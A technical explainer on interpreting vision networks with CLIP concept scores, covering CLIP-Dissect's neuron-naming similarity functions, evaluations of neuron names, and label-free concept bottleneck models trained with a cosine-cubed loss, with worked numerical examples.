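# Learning a mapping from vision backbone features to CLIP concept similarity scores

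## Backbones, CLIP and concept scores

Interpretability research tries to explain in human terms what a neural network computes. One technique for image networks is to fit a small map, usually a linear one, from the network's internal numbers to scores for named concepts such as "a red head" or "a hat". The target scores come from a second model, CLIP, which measures how well an image and a piece of text match. Researchers can then use words to describe what an image model represents, even if it was trained without text, and nobody has to label images by hand.

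### The backbone and its features

A vision backbone is a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called a feature vector. A standard example is ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that researchers usually train on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. Its second-to-last stage outputs 2,048 numbers. The last layer uses them to compute a score for each category, and the network predicts the category with the highest score. To use ResNet-50 as a backbone, researchers remove the last layer and keep the 2,048 numbers as the feature vector, written f(x) for an image x.

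"Frozen" means that the backbone's weights no longer change. A given image therefore always yields the same f(x), and any new component has to use those numbers unchanged. The numbers aren't labeled with concepts. ImageNet classification trains a network to separate 1,000 categories, and nothing in that objective ties the 817th number to redness or feathers.

### How CLIP compares an image with a phrase

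*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and a text encoder turns a phrase into a vector of the same length (512 numbers in one common version). The training data were 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step computes the similarity of every image with every text in a batch of 32,768 pairs, then adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of true pairs and lower that of mismatched pairs.

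The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the sum is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. If both vectors already have length 1, the cosine is u · v.

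CLIP can encode any phrase, not just real captions. A CLIP concept score is the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of a phrase, such as "a red head", and a photograph. The wording affects the score somewhat. Radford and colleagues noticed that web captions are seldom a single word, and found that putting a class name into the template "A photo of a {label}." raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points over the bare name.

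### The concept matrix, and how to read it

The scores for many images and concepts form a table, which *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) calls the concept-activation matrix P. It has one row per image and one column per concept, and the entry P_ij is the dot product of the vector for image i and the vector for concept j. The values below are invented but typical in size.

| | "a red head" | "a hat" | "a citrus fruit" |
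|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a red-headed woodpecker | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Photo of a woman in a straw hat | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Photo of a bowl of lemons | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

In each column, the highest score is for the image that matches the concept. Comparisons within a row are less reliable. For example, the bowl of lemons scores higher for "a hat" than for "a citrus fruit".

All nine values also lie close together, although a cosine can range from −1 to 1. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021), a study of using CLIP to grade image captions, reported no negative values and generally found values between roughly 0 and 0.4. Part of the background is the "modality gap" described in *Mind the Gap* (2022). CLIP's image vectors occupy one region of the shared space and its text vectors another, so even a good caption's vector points in a rather different direction from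 its image's vector. Researchers don't agree on the cause of the gap. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists random initialisation, the training loss and insufficient training among the proposed explanations.

Average scores differ between concepts because the average of column j over all images is the dot product of the average image vector and the text vector for concept j. A phrase whose vector lies near the average image vector therefore tends to score high whatever the image shows. Allingham, Ren and colleagues (2023) ran into this in *A Simple Zero-shot Prompt Weighting Technique to Improve Prompt Ensembling* when they ranked text templates by the size of their scores. Templates containing the word "person" ranked near the top for ImageNet, although they had little to do with the classes. Allingham and colleagues attribute this partly to people who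 happen to be in the test images and partly to the frequency of such words in web captions. The second effect looks small, since the correlation between a word's frequency and its average score was only 0.09.

To correct this, they subtract from each score the average for that phrase. In the table, the column averages are 0.20, 0.24 and 0.15. After subtraction, the scores for the lemons are −0.04, −0.03 and +0.05, so "a citrus fruit" ranks first. Subtracting the average image vector from every image vector has the same effect on all columns at once. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) centres image and text vectors in this way, then rescales them to length 1, which brings the average similarity between images and captions to zero.

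Other methods also adjust each concept's scores separately. *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues, 2023) retrieves images whose similarity to a concept is at least three standard deviations above that concept's mean. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) rescales each concept's scores to run from 0 to 1.

Even a stretched score is not a probability that the concept is present. CLIP yields probabilities only when one image is compared with several texts. The standard method multiplies the cosines by a constant, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100, and then applies the softmax function, which exponentiates the results and divides each by their sum. A course notebook on CLIP, *Lesson 5*, gives the cosines of one image with three texts as 0.143, 0.180 and 0.138. The second text gets a probability of 96% with a multiplier of 100, but 34% with no multiplier.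 Adding a fourth text with a cosine of 0.190 lowers the 96% to 27%, although neither the image nor the second text has changed. Softmax probabilities show which of the texts fits best, which is a different problem from scoring concepts that can all be present together.

A high CLIP score for a concept does not necessarily mean that the concept is visible in the image. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) compared CLIP scores for bird parts across three groups of photographs. The average score was 0.156 when the part was visible, 0.156 when the bird was of the same species but the part was not visible, and 0.127 when the bird was of a different species. In this test, the score varied with the species but hardly at all with whether the part was visible.

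### Concept bottleneck models

Concept scores are mainly used in concept bottleneck models, which are image classifiers that predict entirely from a layer of named concepts. A backbone computes features from the image, a second component turns the features into one score per concept, and a final classifier, typically linear, turns the scores into a class. A linear classifier multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results, so the weighted scores show how much each concept contributed to a prediction.

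A person can also change a score by hand to see how the prediction changes. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) includes an ImageNet photograph of a strainer that the model classified as a poke bonnet, a kind of hat. The score for "a hat" was 2.70, on a scale where each concept has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Setting that score to 0 changed the prediction to "strainer".

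Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) set out the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* and tested it on two tasks. The first was grading arthritis in 36,369 knee x-rays, using ten clinical concepts rated by radiologists, such as bone spurs. The second was identifying 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. They separately measured task accuracy, which is how well the model predicts the final answer, and concept accuracy, which is how well its concept scores match the human labels. The bottleneck did little harm to task accuracy. Their best bottleneck model for birds misidentified 19.9% of them, against 17.5% for an ordinary network, and on the x-rays two of the three bottleneck versions did slightly better than the ordinary network.

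The trouble was the labels. Somebody has to say, for every training image, which concepts are present. For the birds that comes to about 1.3 million judgements (11,788 times 112), and these were noisy enough that Koh and colleagues replaced the labels of individual photographs with the majority label for the species. The ImageNet model of Oikarinen and colleagues uses 4,505 concepts. Labelling 1.28 million images for all of them would take nearly 5.8 billion judgements. In most applications no such labels exist, as Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) point out in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*

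CLIP removes this burden. Each image goes through the image encoder once and each phrase through the text encoder once, and multiplying the image embeddings by the text embeddings gives the whole matrix P. Changing the list of concepts requires encoding only the new phrases.

### Why the backbone needs a map

If the backbone is CLIP's own image encoder, little work remains, because its output can be compared directly with text. Some concept bottleneck models do this and feed the CLIP scores straight into the final classifier. But a user may want to understand a different network they already have. Moayeri and colleagues also mention cases in which another model is smaller than CLIP or more accurate in a particular field.

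A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has no text encoder. Its feature vector has 2,048 entries, while CLIP's text vector for "a red head" may have 512, so the cosine between them is undefined. Even if the lengths matched, the two networks were trained separately, so there is no reason for the tenth entry of one to correspond to the tenth entry of the other. The correspondence has to be learned from examples, which are easy to collect because the images need no labels. Running the backbone and CLIP on the same images gives a pair for each image, f(x) and CLIP's output, from which to fit a map.

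There are two ways to fit the mapping. The first predicts the columns of P by learning a set of weights for each concept that turns f(x) into that concept's score. Oikarinen and colleagues learn these weights with an objective called cosine-cubed similarity, while *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) uses linear regression on the internal activations of a large multimodal model. The second predicts CLIP's entire image vector from f(x), then compares the predicted vector with text. Moayeri and colleagues use this method, and their affine aligner (a linear map plus a constant) reappears in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025).

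### Three separate questions

Suppose a map of either kind gives a photograph of a woodpecker a high score for "a red head". Before concluding that the backbone recognised the bird by its red head, we would have to answer three questions, each of which needs its own evidence.

Predicting a bird's species correctly doesn't show that the score for "red head" matches the bird in the picture. Debole and colleagues found that models trained on the outputs of systems like CLIP can often predict the right class from poor concept scores.

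A high predicted score for "a red head" doesn't prove that the backbone's features encode colour. The map is trained to reproduce CLIP's scores, and CLIP may give woodpeckers in general a high score for that concept. If so, the map could predict the same score from features that encode only the species.

The backbone may not use a concept that can be recovered from its features. For example, head colour might be perfectly recoverable from the 2,048 numbers even if the network's original last layer gives it no weight and identifies the bird by its beak or by the tree trunk behind it.

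## Comparing a neuron's activations with CLIP scores: CLIP-Dissect

Naming the neurons a backbone already has is a simpler use of the concept matrix P than fitting a map to CLIP's scores. In CLIP-Dissect, the method for which Oikarinen and Weng defined P, a neuron "means" a concept if it responds strongly to the same images that CLIP scores highly for that concept. The neuron's activation pattern (the list of its values over all the images) should therefore resemble the concept's column of P.

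CLIP-Dissect names neurons without concept labels or training, whereas earlier methods relied on human labels. Network Dissection (2017) compares the image regions that activate a neuron with regions that people outlined and labelled in the Broden dataset, so it can only give names that occur in Broden. MILAN (2022) uses a captioning model trained on people's descriptions of the images that activate neurons most.

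### The three steps

CLIP-Dissect takes a network, a set of N probe images and a list of M concepts. The probe images can be any photographs, and the default concepts are the 20,000 most common English words.

1. Compute P for the probe images and the concepts.
2. Record the neuron. Each probe image goes through the network, and neuron k contributes one number per image. In a convolutional network, "neuron" here means a channel, which outputs a grid of values covering the image, and the method takes the average of the grid. The N averages form the activation pattern q_k. In the last hidden stage of a ResNet-50, these averages are the 2,048 entries of the feature vector f(x), so CLIP-Dissect can put a name to each entry.
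3. Pick the name. A similarity function compares q_k with every column of P, and the concept with the highest similarity becomes the neuron's name.

CLIP-Dissect took just under 4 minutes to name all the neurons in five layers of a ResNet-50 on one graphics card. The same job took 55 minutes with MILAN and more than four hours with Network Dissection.

### Four similarity functions

The results depend heavily on the similarity function used in the third step. Oikarinen and Weng compared four, starting with the plain cosine between the pattern q_k and the concept's column of P. Cosine does badly, and they suspect that it gives too much weight to images that hardly activate the neuron. The invented scores for the woodpecker, the woman in a straw hat and the bowl of lemons show how this can happen. Suppose a neuron's values for the three photographs are 0, 0 and 1. Its cosine is 0.75 with "a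 citrus fruit" and 0.50 with "a hat", so it is correctly labelled "a citrus fruit". If we add 10 to every value, the lemons still score 1 higher than the other photographs, but the cosines become 0.982 for "a citrus fruit" and 0.984 for "a hat", so the label changes to "a hat". The neuron's values are now nearly equal relative to their size, so cosine favours the concept whose scores vary least relative to their average. Subtracting the mean from each list before taking the cosine gives the Pearson correlation, which is 0.99 for "a citrus fruit" and −0.60 for "a hat", whatever constant we add.

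Rank reorder compares orderings:

sim = −‖q′_k − q_k‖_p

Here q′_k contains the neuron's values, rearranged so that the largest is at the image with the highest concept score, the next largest at the image with the second-highest score, and so on. If the neuron and the concept rank the images identically, the values stay in place and the similarity is 0, its maximum. If a neuron's values are (5, 1, 0) and the concept ranks the top two images in the opposite order, q′_k is (1, 5, 0). With p = 3, the value used in the experiments, the similarity is about −5.0. Only the order of the concept scores matters, so their average and spread have no effect. The experiments applied the function to the 5% of images that activate each neuron most.

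WPMI (weighted pointwise mutual information) also leaves out most of the images. It uses a set B_k of the images that activate the neuron most, 28 of them in the experiments:

WPMI = log p(t_m | B_k) − λ log p(t_m)

A softmax over the concept list turns each image's row of P into probabilities. The term p(t_m | B_k) is the product of concept t_m's probabilities over the images in B_k, so it is high when the concept suits all of them. The other term, p(t_m), is the average of this product over all the neurons in the layer. It penalizes concepts that score high for almost any image, and the constant λ sets the size of the penalty.

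SoftWPMI removes the sharp cut-off at 28 images. Each image x has a probability p(x ∈ B_k) of belonging to the set, which falls in a straight line from 0.998 for the most activating image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is 0 for all others. The first term of WPMI becomes

Σ_x log(1 + p(x ∈ B_k) · (p(t_m | x) − 1))

An image with membership 0 adds log 1, which is 0. An image with membership 1 would add log p(t_m | x), exactly as in WPMI. Membership drops only from 0.998 for the top image to 0.97 for the hundredth, but this has a large effect. With 20,000 candidate words, p(t_m | x) is tiny, so the same small increase in it counts about 15 times as much for the top image (0.998/0.002 = 499) as for the hundredth (0.97/0.03 ≈ 32).

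### Tests on neurons with a known meaning

In the last layer of a classifier, each neuron computes the score for one class, so its correct name is the class name. Oikarinen and Weng used this to check names without human raters. In one test, they named the last-layer neurons of an ImageNet ResNet-50, using the 1,000 ImageNet class names as candidates. The table gives the share of neurons that received exactly the right name.

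| Probe images | Cosine | Rank reorder | WPMI | SoftWPMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photos, 100 categories) | 8.5% | 36.3% | 23.8% | 46.2% |
| Broden | 5.7% | 57.5% | 47.1% | 70.5% |
| ImageNet validation set | 15.9% | 89.8% | 87.0% | 95.0% |
| ImageNet validation set and Broden | 11.4% | 89.9% | 86.9% | 95.4% |
| Average | 10.4% | 68.4% | 61.2% | 76.8% |

The WPMI figures somewhat overstate its performance, because its settings were the ones that worked best on the final layer of a ResNet-50. But tuning can hardly explain the gap between cosine and the other similarity functions. The choice of probe images matters almost as much as the function. SoftWPMI named 95.0% of the neurons correctly with photographs like those in the training data, but fewer than half with CIFAR-100 images.

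The comparison with Network Dissection used a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, a collection of scenes in 365 categories. Broden's vocabulary includes 267 of the category names, so both methods could give the exact name for the neurons of those categories. CLIP-Dissect did so for 58.05% of them and Network Dissection for 43.82%, although both used Broden's images and only Network Dissection had the human labels.

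MILAN generates free-text descriptions, which rarely match a class name exactly. Oikarinen and Weng therefore used a sentence encoder to measure how similar each description was to the class name, where 1 is a perfect match. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, MILAN averaged 0.28, Network Dissection 0.30 and CLIP-Dissect 0.53. Part of CLIP-Dissect's lead came from its longer word list. It scored 0.42 with Broden's concepts or with 3,000 common words, 0.47 with 10,000 words, and 0.97 with the class names themselves.

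### Names for hidden neurons

Final-layer neurons are an easy case because training ties each one to a single named class. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026), which presents a newer naming method, points out that tests against class names cannot assess descriptions of neurons in the layer before, whose outputs serve as backbone features.

Two evaluators rated the names CLIP-Dissect gave to 500 randomly chosen hidden neurons, 50 from each of five layers in two networks. They looked at the ten images that activated each neuron most and answered whether the name matched, with yes scored as 1, maybe as 0.5 and no as 0. The average score was 0.655. Oikarinen and Weng report this as a good match for 65.5% of the neurons, but two maybes count as much as one yes in that average. Layer averages ranged from 0.41 to 0.815, and the evaluators gave the same answer for 68.4% of the neurons. In a larger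 crowdsourced study, the names averaged 3.57 on a five-point scale. Raters were fairly generous even to randomly chosen words, which averaged 2.61.

CLIP-Dissect also reports a test without human raters. For each image, it finds the hidden neuron that contributed most to the predicted class, then guesses the class whose name is closest to that neuron's description. The guess was right for 10.28% of images with CLIP-Dissect's descriptions, 3.36% with Network Dissection's and 2.31% with MILAN's. High accuracy was unlikely because the neuron with the largest contribution often has a different role from the class.

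CLIP-Dissect returns a name even for a neuron that has no clear meaning. It labeled one first-layer neuron "music", but neither MILAN nor human annotators could find a clear concept for it. A low similarity score is some indication that a name is unreliable. Neurons with a SoftWPMI score above 0.16 had an average rating of 0.75, compared with 0.53 for the rest.

### Three hard cases

Some neurons respond to several concepts. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes neuron 136 in the last hidden stage of a ResNet-50, whose highest activations come from snow and skiing and whose lower ones come from dog-like animals. SoftWPMI would miss the dog-like animals because it uses only the top 100 images. To measure how much of a neuron's effect those images account for, Oikarinen and Weng set each neuron to zero in turn and recorded the change in the network's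 accuracy and loss on each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. On average, the top 100 images accounted for only 1.5% of a neuron's total effect, and the top half of the images accounted for 77%.

They instead describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. For example, the description of neuron 136 begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) had already used logical combinations such as "cat OR dog". *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) mentions a variant that splits a neuron's activation range into five parts and finds a separate combination for each.

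CLIP-Dissect can also identify concepts that are absent from the probe images. CIFAR-100 contains no dogs or birds, yet when it was used as the probe set, CLIP-Dissect gave the correct breed for 46 of 118 final-layer dog neurons and the correct species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. It identified heron neurons from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. Network Dissection cannot do this because a concept that never appears has no labelled regions to overlap with. CLIP-Dissect only requires the neuron and CLIP to rank the available pictures in a similar way, so a match does not mean that any of the pictures shows the concept.

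Neuron-naming methods generally share the weakness that their names depend on the probe images. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) ran Network Dissection on the same neurons with two different image sets. Of 123 neurons, 69 received very different names. Only 7 of those 69 responded strongly to both concepts, so neurons with multiple meanings explain few of the changes. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, randomly resampled one probe set 100 times and named ResNet-50 neurons on each sample. CLIP-Dissect's names changed more than Network Dissection's and tended to be more abstract (for example, "fostering" and "bibliographic").

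The third difficulty arises when two concepts have nearly equal columns. CLIP-Dissect named one early neuron "zebra" when it probably detects stripes, and another "underwater" when it probably detects blue. If most striped things in the probe images are zebras, the two columns are almost the same and small accidents decide the winner. Yan and colleagues derive a limit on the chance of picking the wrong concept, which for several common similarity measures is at most

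|C| · exp(−Δ² n / 4Q²)

where |C| is the number of candidate concepts, n is the number of probe images, Q is a constant, and Δ is the gap in true similarity between the best concept and the runner-up. Halving the gap means that it takes four times as many images to get the same guarantee, and with no gap there is no guarantee at all. They suggest reporting a set of plausible names instead of one. Different images can help where more of the same cannot. Photographs of striped shirts would separate "stripes" from "zebra", provided that CLIP scores them differently. For bird parts, where CLIP's average score was the same whether or not the part was visible, even well-chosen photographs might not be enough.

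### Which measures pass later tests

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) evaluates a neuron's name by giving the name to a text-to-image model and checking whether the generated pictures activate the neuron more than ordinary photographs do. One score, AUC, is the share of pairs of a generated picture and a photograph in which the generated picture produces the higher activation, so 0.5 is chance. The other, MAD, is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of images, divided by the standard deviation of the activations for the ordinary photographs. On final-layer neurons of four networks, correct names had average AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99, and random names 0.44 to 0.49.

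*CoSy* then tested names for 50 neurons from the second-to-last layer of each of six networks. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect reached an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.44 for MILAN and 0.96 for INVERT, a method that picks names by their AUC on labelled images. CLIP-Dissect did less well on a vision transformer, scoring 0.78 against INVERT's 0.89. Scores were generally lower in earlier layers. CoSy is still used, for instance in *LINE* (2026), which introduces another naming method.

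Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, found a flaw in both of CoSy's scores. They imagine a neuron that responds only to pets, and six probe images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. All the images that activate the neuron show an animal, so the name "animal" has perfect recall. All the dog images activate the neuron, so "dog" has perfect precision. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of images that both show the concept and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of the two. It is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal", so of the three measures, only IoU scores the correct name above both others.

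They turned this into two tests. The missing-labels test randomly deletes half of the correct concept's positive labels, to imitate a name that is too specific. The extra-labels test doubles the number of positive labels by adding random ones, to imitate a name that is too general. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. The table shows how often each measure did so, averaged over neurons in vision and language models. To pass, a measure had to exceed 90% both in this evaluation and in a parallel test on simulated neurons.

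| Measure | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Pass |
| Cosine | 99.5% | 99.3% | Pass |
| AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) | 95.6% | 99.5% | Pass |
| F1 (harmonic mean of precision and recall) | 93.7% | 99.8% | Pass |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Pass |
| WPMI | 95.9% | 58.8% | Borderline |
| AUC as used in CoSy | 52.8% | 100.0% | Fail |
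| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% | Fail |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fail |

The other nine measures failed or were borderline. WPMI passed with some settings and failed with others. SoftWPMI and rank reorder were not among the 18 measures tested.

These results weaken the evidence for CLIP-Dissect's hidden-neuron names. Showing raters only the most activating images amounts to measuring recall, so the 65.5% figure can't be used to detect names that are too general. CoSy's scores are a poor way to detect names that are too specific. A stricter test is to predict a neuron's activations on new images from its description alone. In the linear-explanations study, Oikarinen and Weng found that descriptions from CLIP-Dissect, MILAN and Network Dissection all predicted these activations poorly.

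Cosine passes the 2025 tests even though it named only 10% of neurons correctly in CLIP-Dissect, probably because the concept scores were different. The 2025 tests used labels of 0 and 1, so images without the concept added nothing to the dot product, whereas CLIP's scores are well above zero for almost every image. Cosine is also still sensitive to the average activation. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to all the activations in a bird model, cosine's score for telling correct names from incorrect ones fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while every other measure was unaffected. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend Pearson correlation instead.

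### From naming a neuron to training one

A similarity function takes a neuron's activations and a concept's scores and returns one number. CLIP-Dissect fixes the neuron and searches through the concepts, but one could also fix the concept and search for a neuron. Yan and colleagues therefore describe naming neurons as roughly the inverse of machine learning.

The new neuron is then a weighted sum of the backbone's features, w · f(x), trained to resemble one column of P, such as the one for "a red head". The backbone does not need a red-head neuron, as long as some combination of its 2,048 features follows CLIP's scores. Training by gradient descent requires a similarity measure that responds to small changes in w. SoftWPMI is unsuitable because it depends only on how the neuron ranks the images, and a small change in w usually leaves the ranking unchanged. Label-free concept bottleneck models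 use cosine-cubed similarity, which standardises both lists and then cubes their entries, so that the most activating images still count most.

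## Training a projection layer with the cosine-cubed objective

A label-free concept bottleneck model (LF-CBM), introduced by Oikarinen and colleagues, trains one new neuron per concept on the backbone's features. The weights of these neurons form a matrix, the projection layer W_c.

### The procedure

Oikarinen and colleagues generated the concepts by asking GPT-3 for the most important features of each class, the things commonly seen around it, and its superclasses. They deleted phrases longer than 30 characters, phrases too similar to a class name, near-duplicates, and phrases with low CLIP scores on every training image. The remaining M concepts then go through five steps.

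1. Save the inputs and the targets. Run the backbone and CLIP on all N training images to get the feature vectors f(x), with d₀ entries each, and the matrix P.
2. Start from random weights. W_c has M rows and d₀ columns. Row i holds the weights of neuron i, so the product W_c f(x) is a list of M outputs, one per concept.
3. Train W_c with Adam, a common form of gradient descent, to reduce the loss given below.
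4. Stop when the similarity between neurons and concepts starts to fall on validation images, which play no part in adjusting the weights.
5. Delete every neuron whose similarity to its concept on the validation images is below 0.45.

The images' class labels play no part in these steps. They come in afterwards, to train the final linear classifier.

With 4,505 concepts and the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, W_c contains about 9.2 million weights. Row i affects only neuron i and the backbone is frozen, so Adam in effect solves 4,505 separate problems at the same time.

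### The loss, part by part

The loss is

L(W_c) = −Σ_i (q̄_i³ · p̄_i³) / (‖q̄_i³‖ ‖p̄_i³‖)

The sum runs over the M concepts. The list q_i contains the N outputs of neuron i, one per training image, and p_i is column i of P, which contains CLIP's N scores for the same concept. A bar means that the list has been standardised by subtracting its mean from every entry and dividing by its standard deviation. The exponent cubes each entry separately. Each term is the cosine similarity between the two cubed lists, which lies between −1 and 1, and the minus sign means that minimising the loss maximises the similarity.

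CLIP gives different phrases different average scores. Subtracting the mean removes this offset, so the neurons don't have to reproduce it and the projection layer needs no constant term.

Dividing by the standard deviation does not affect the cosine-cubed similarity, because multiplying a list by a positive constant c multiplies its cubes by c³, which changes the length of the cubed vector but not its direction. The code that Oikarinen and Weng released with CLIP-Dissect includes a cosine-cubed function that subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

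Without the cube, each term would be the Pearson correlation between the neuron's outputs and CLIP's scores. Cubing keeps the sign of each entry but gives the large ones more weight. An image three standard deviations above the mean in both lists adds 27 × 27 = 729 to the dot product, while an image one standard deviation above the mean in both adds 1. Without cubing, the two images would add 9 and 1.

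Cubing concentrates the measure on images with extreme scores. If the scores are normally distributed, about 4.6% of images lie more than two standard deviations from the mean. For a neuron that matches CLIP perfectly, those images contribute 26% of the dot product without the cube and 78% with it.

Oikarinen and colleagues added the cube to make the measure more sensitive to highly activating images, but the formula weights images with unusually low scores just as strongly. This probably matters little for most concepts, because an object that appears in few images should give its column of scores a long tail only on the high side.

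### A worked example

In this example, five images have centred CLIP scores p = (2, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −1) for some concept. The first image scores well above the others. Two neurons respond to the five images as follows.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Cosine with p | Cosine-cubed with p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP scores p | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 | | |
| Neuron A | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
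| Neuron B | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 | −1 | 0.46 | 0.08 |

Neuron A matches p on the top image but has the other four values in the wrong order. Its dot product with p is 4, and both lists have a squared length of 6.5, so the cosine is 4/6.5 = 0.62. Cubing turns p into (8, 0.125, −0.125, −1, −1) and A into (8, −1, −1, 0.125, −0.125). The dot product is now 64 and both squared lengths are 66.03, so the cosine rises to 0.97 because the other four images have almost no effect on it.

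Neuron B gives the top image only an average response but ranks the other four in the same order as CLIP. Its plain cosine is 2.5/√(6.5 × 4.5) = 0.46. After cubing, the dot product is 2.41 and the squared lengths are 66.03 and 13.41, so the similarity falls to 0.08.

All the lists in the table have a mean of zero, so the plain cosine equals the Pearson correlation. A scores moderately higher than B on plain cosine, but cosine-cubed gives A a nearly perfect score and B a very low one.

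A is the better neuron for finding the images that show a concept most clearly. But a concept bottleneck model also uses the scores of ordinary images, and low scores can count as evidence. When the bird model of Oikarinen and colleagues identified a red-headed woodpecker, the high score for "a red head" contributed most, but the absence of "a rosy breast" also raised the model's confidence. If few birds in the dataset have a rosy breast, most images will have CLIP scores slightly below the average for that phrase, and the cube gives those images very little weight.

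### How the cube affects training

The cube also changes how strongly each image influences the weights. If training raises neuron B's response to image 1 from 0 to 0.1, the plain dot product increases by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, but the cubed one increases by only 0.001 × 8 = 0.008, ignoring the small shift in the mean. If the response rises from 1 to 1.1 instead, the plain dot product again increases by 0.2, but the cubed one increases by about 2.65. A neuron with an average response to an image therefore gets almost no direct push to respond more strongly, even when CLIP scores that image highest.

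Real training is less fragile than this example because the same weights produce the neuron's responses to all images. If the neuron already responds to some photographs of red-headed birds, strengthening those responses will usually strengthen its response to similar photographs.

Without the cube, ordinary linear regression could solve the problem in one exact calculation, since it finds the weighted sum of features that has the highest correlation with the target. No such calculation exists for cosine-cubed similarity, so training has to improve the weights step by step, and the result may depend on the random starting values.

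Small training batches add another complication. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which trains concept neurons with the same loss, standardises the scores within each batch. If a batch contains no example of a rare concept, some image in it will still have the highest CLIP score for that concept, and the cube will give that image the most weight.

### What the loss leaves free

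The loss compares each neuron's outputs across images with one column of CLIP scores, and never compares two concepts within the same image. Multiplying a row of W_c by 10 makes that neuron's outputs ten times larger but doesn't change the loss. One neuron's outputs could therefore range from −0.2 to 0.9 and another's from −200 to 900, with both matching CLIP equally well. Comparing their raw outputs for a photograph wouldn't show which concept fits it better.

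Oikarinen and colleagues therefore standardise each neuron's outputs over the training images before fitting the classifier. This puts the concepts on a common scale, but that scale measures how unusual an output is rather than how well the phrase describes the image.

Standardising a neuron's outputs doesn't supply a threshold for "present". For example, two neurons could detect their concepts perfectly, each with one output for "present" and another for "absent". If the first concept appears in half of the images, its standardised scores are 1 and −1. If the second appears in 1% of the images, its scores are about 9.9 and −0.1. A score of 1 therefore means "present" for the first concept but is far below the "present" score for the second.

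The 0-to-1 rescaling in *CHOQOLATE* has the same limitation, because the highest-scoring training image gets a score of 1 whether or not the concept is visible in it.

Standardising also removes the original spread of CLIP's scores. In a collection of bird photographs, nearly every image shows feathers, so the scores for "feathers" may differ only slightly and for incidental reasons, such as lighting. The loss gives these small differences as much weight as the large differences for "a red head". A neuron can then closely match CLIP's column of "feathers" scores without distinguishing birds from things that lack feathers.

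### Does the cube help?

Oikarinen and colleagues tested the new measure by repeating CLIP-Dissect's test on the final-layer neurons of an ImageNet ResNet-50. The table averages results over the same four sets of probe images. The exact-name column uses the class names as candidates, and the closeness column uses 20,000 common words. The Pearson row marks the missing comparison.

| Similarity function | Subtracts the mean? | Favours extreme images? | Exact names | Closeness to class name |
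|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cosine | No | No | 10.38% | 0.258 |
| Pearson correlation | Yes | No | – | – |
| Cosine-cubed | Yes | Yes | 63.33% | 0.452 |
| SoftWPMI | Not needed (uses ranks) | Yes (top 100 only) | 76.78% | 0.453 |

Cosine-cubed matched SoftWPMI when choosing from common words but was less accurate when picking the exact class. The gap was smallest with ImageNet validation images (87.4% against 95.0%) and much larger with Broden (49.4% against 70.5%). Since SoftWPMI cannot provide a gradient, some loss of accuracy may be acceptable in a measure that can train a neuron.

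The rise from 10.38% with plain cosine to 63.33% with cosine cubed is harder to interpret, because it combines the effects of centring and cubing. The cosine formula in the CLIP-Dissect paper by Oikarinen and Weng does not subtract the mean from either list, and neither does their code, which the notebook behind the published comparison uses. The later paper by Oikarinen and colleagues reports the same accuracies for cosine.

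Centring alone could account for much of it. Adding a constant to a neuron's outputs can change the name that plain cosine picks, as the example with the bowl of lemons showed. Even when a neuron's outputs average zero, plain cosine favours concepts whose scores vary a lot relative to their average, regardless of the neuron. This is because plain cosine then equals the Pearson correlation multiplied by the standard deviation of the concept's scores and divided by their root mean square.

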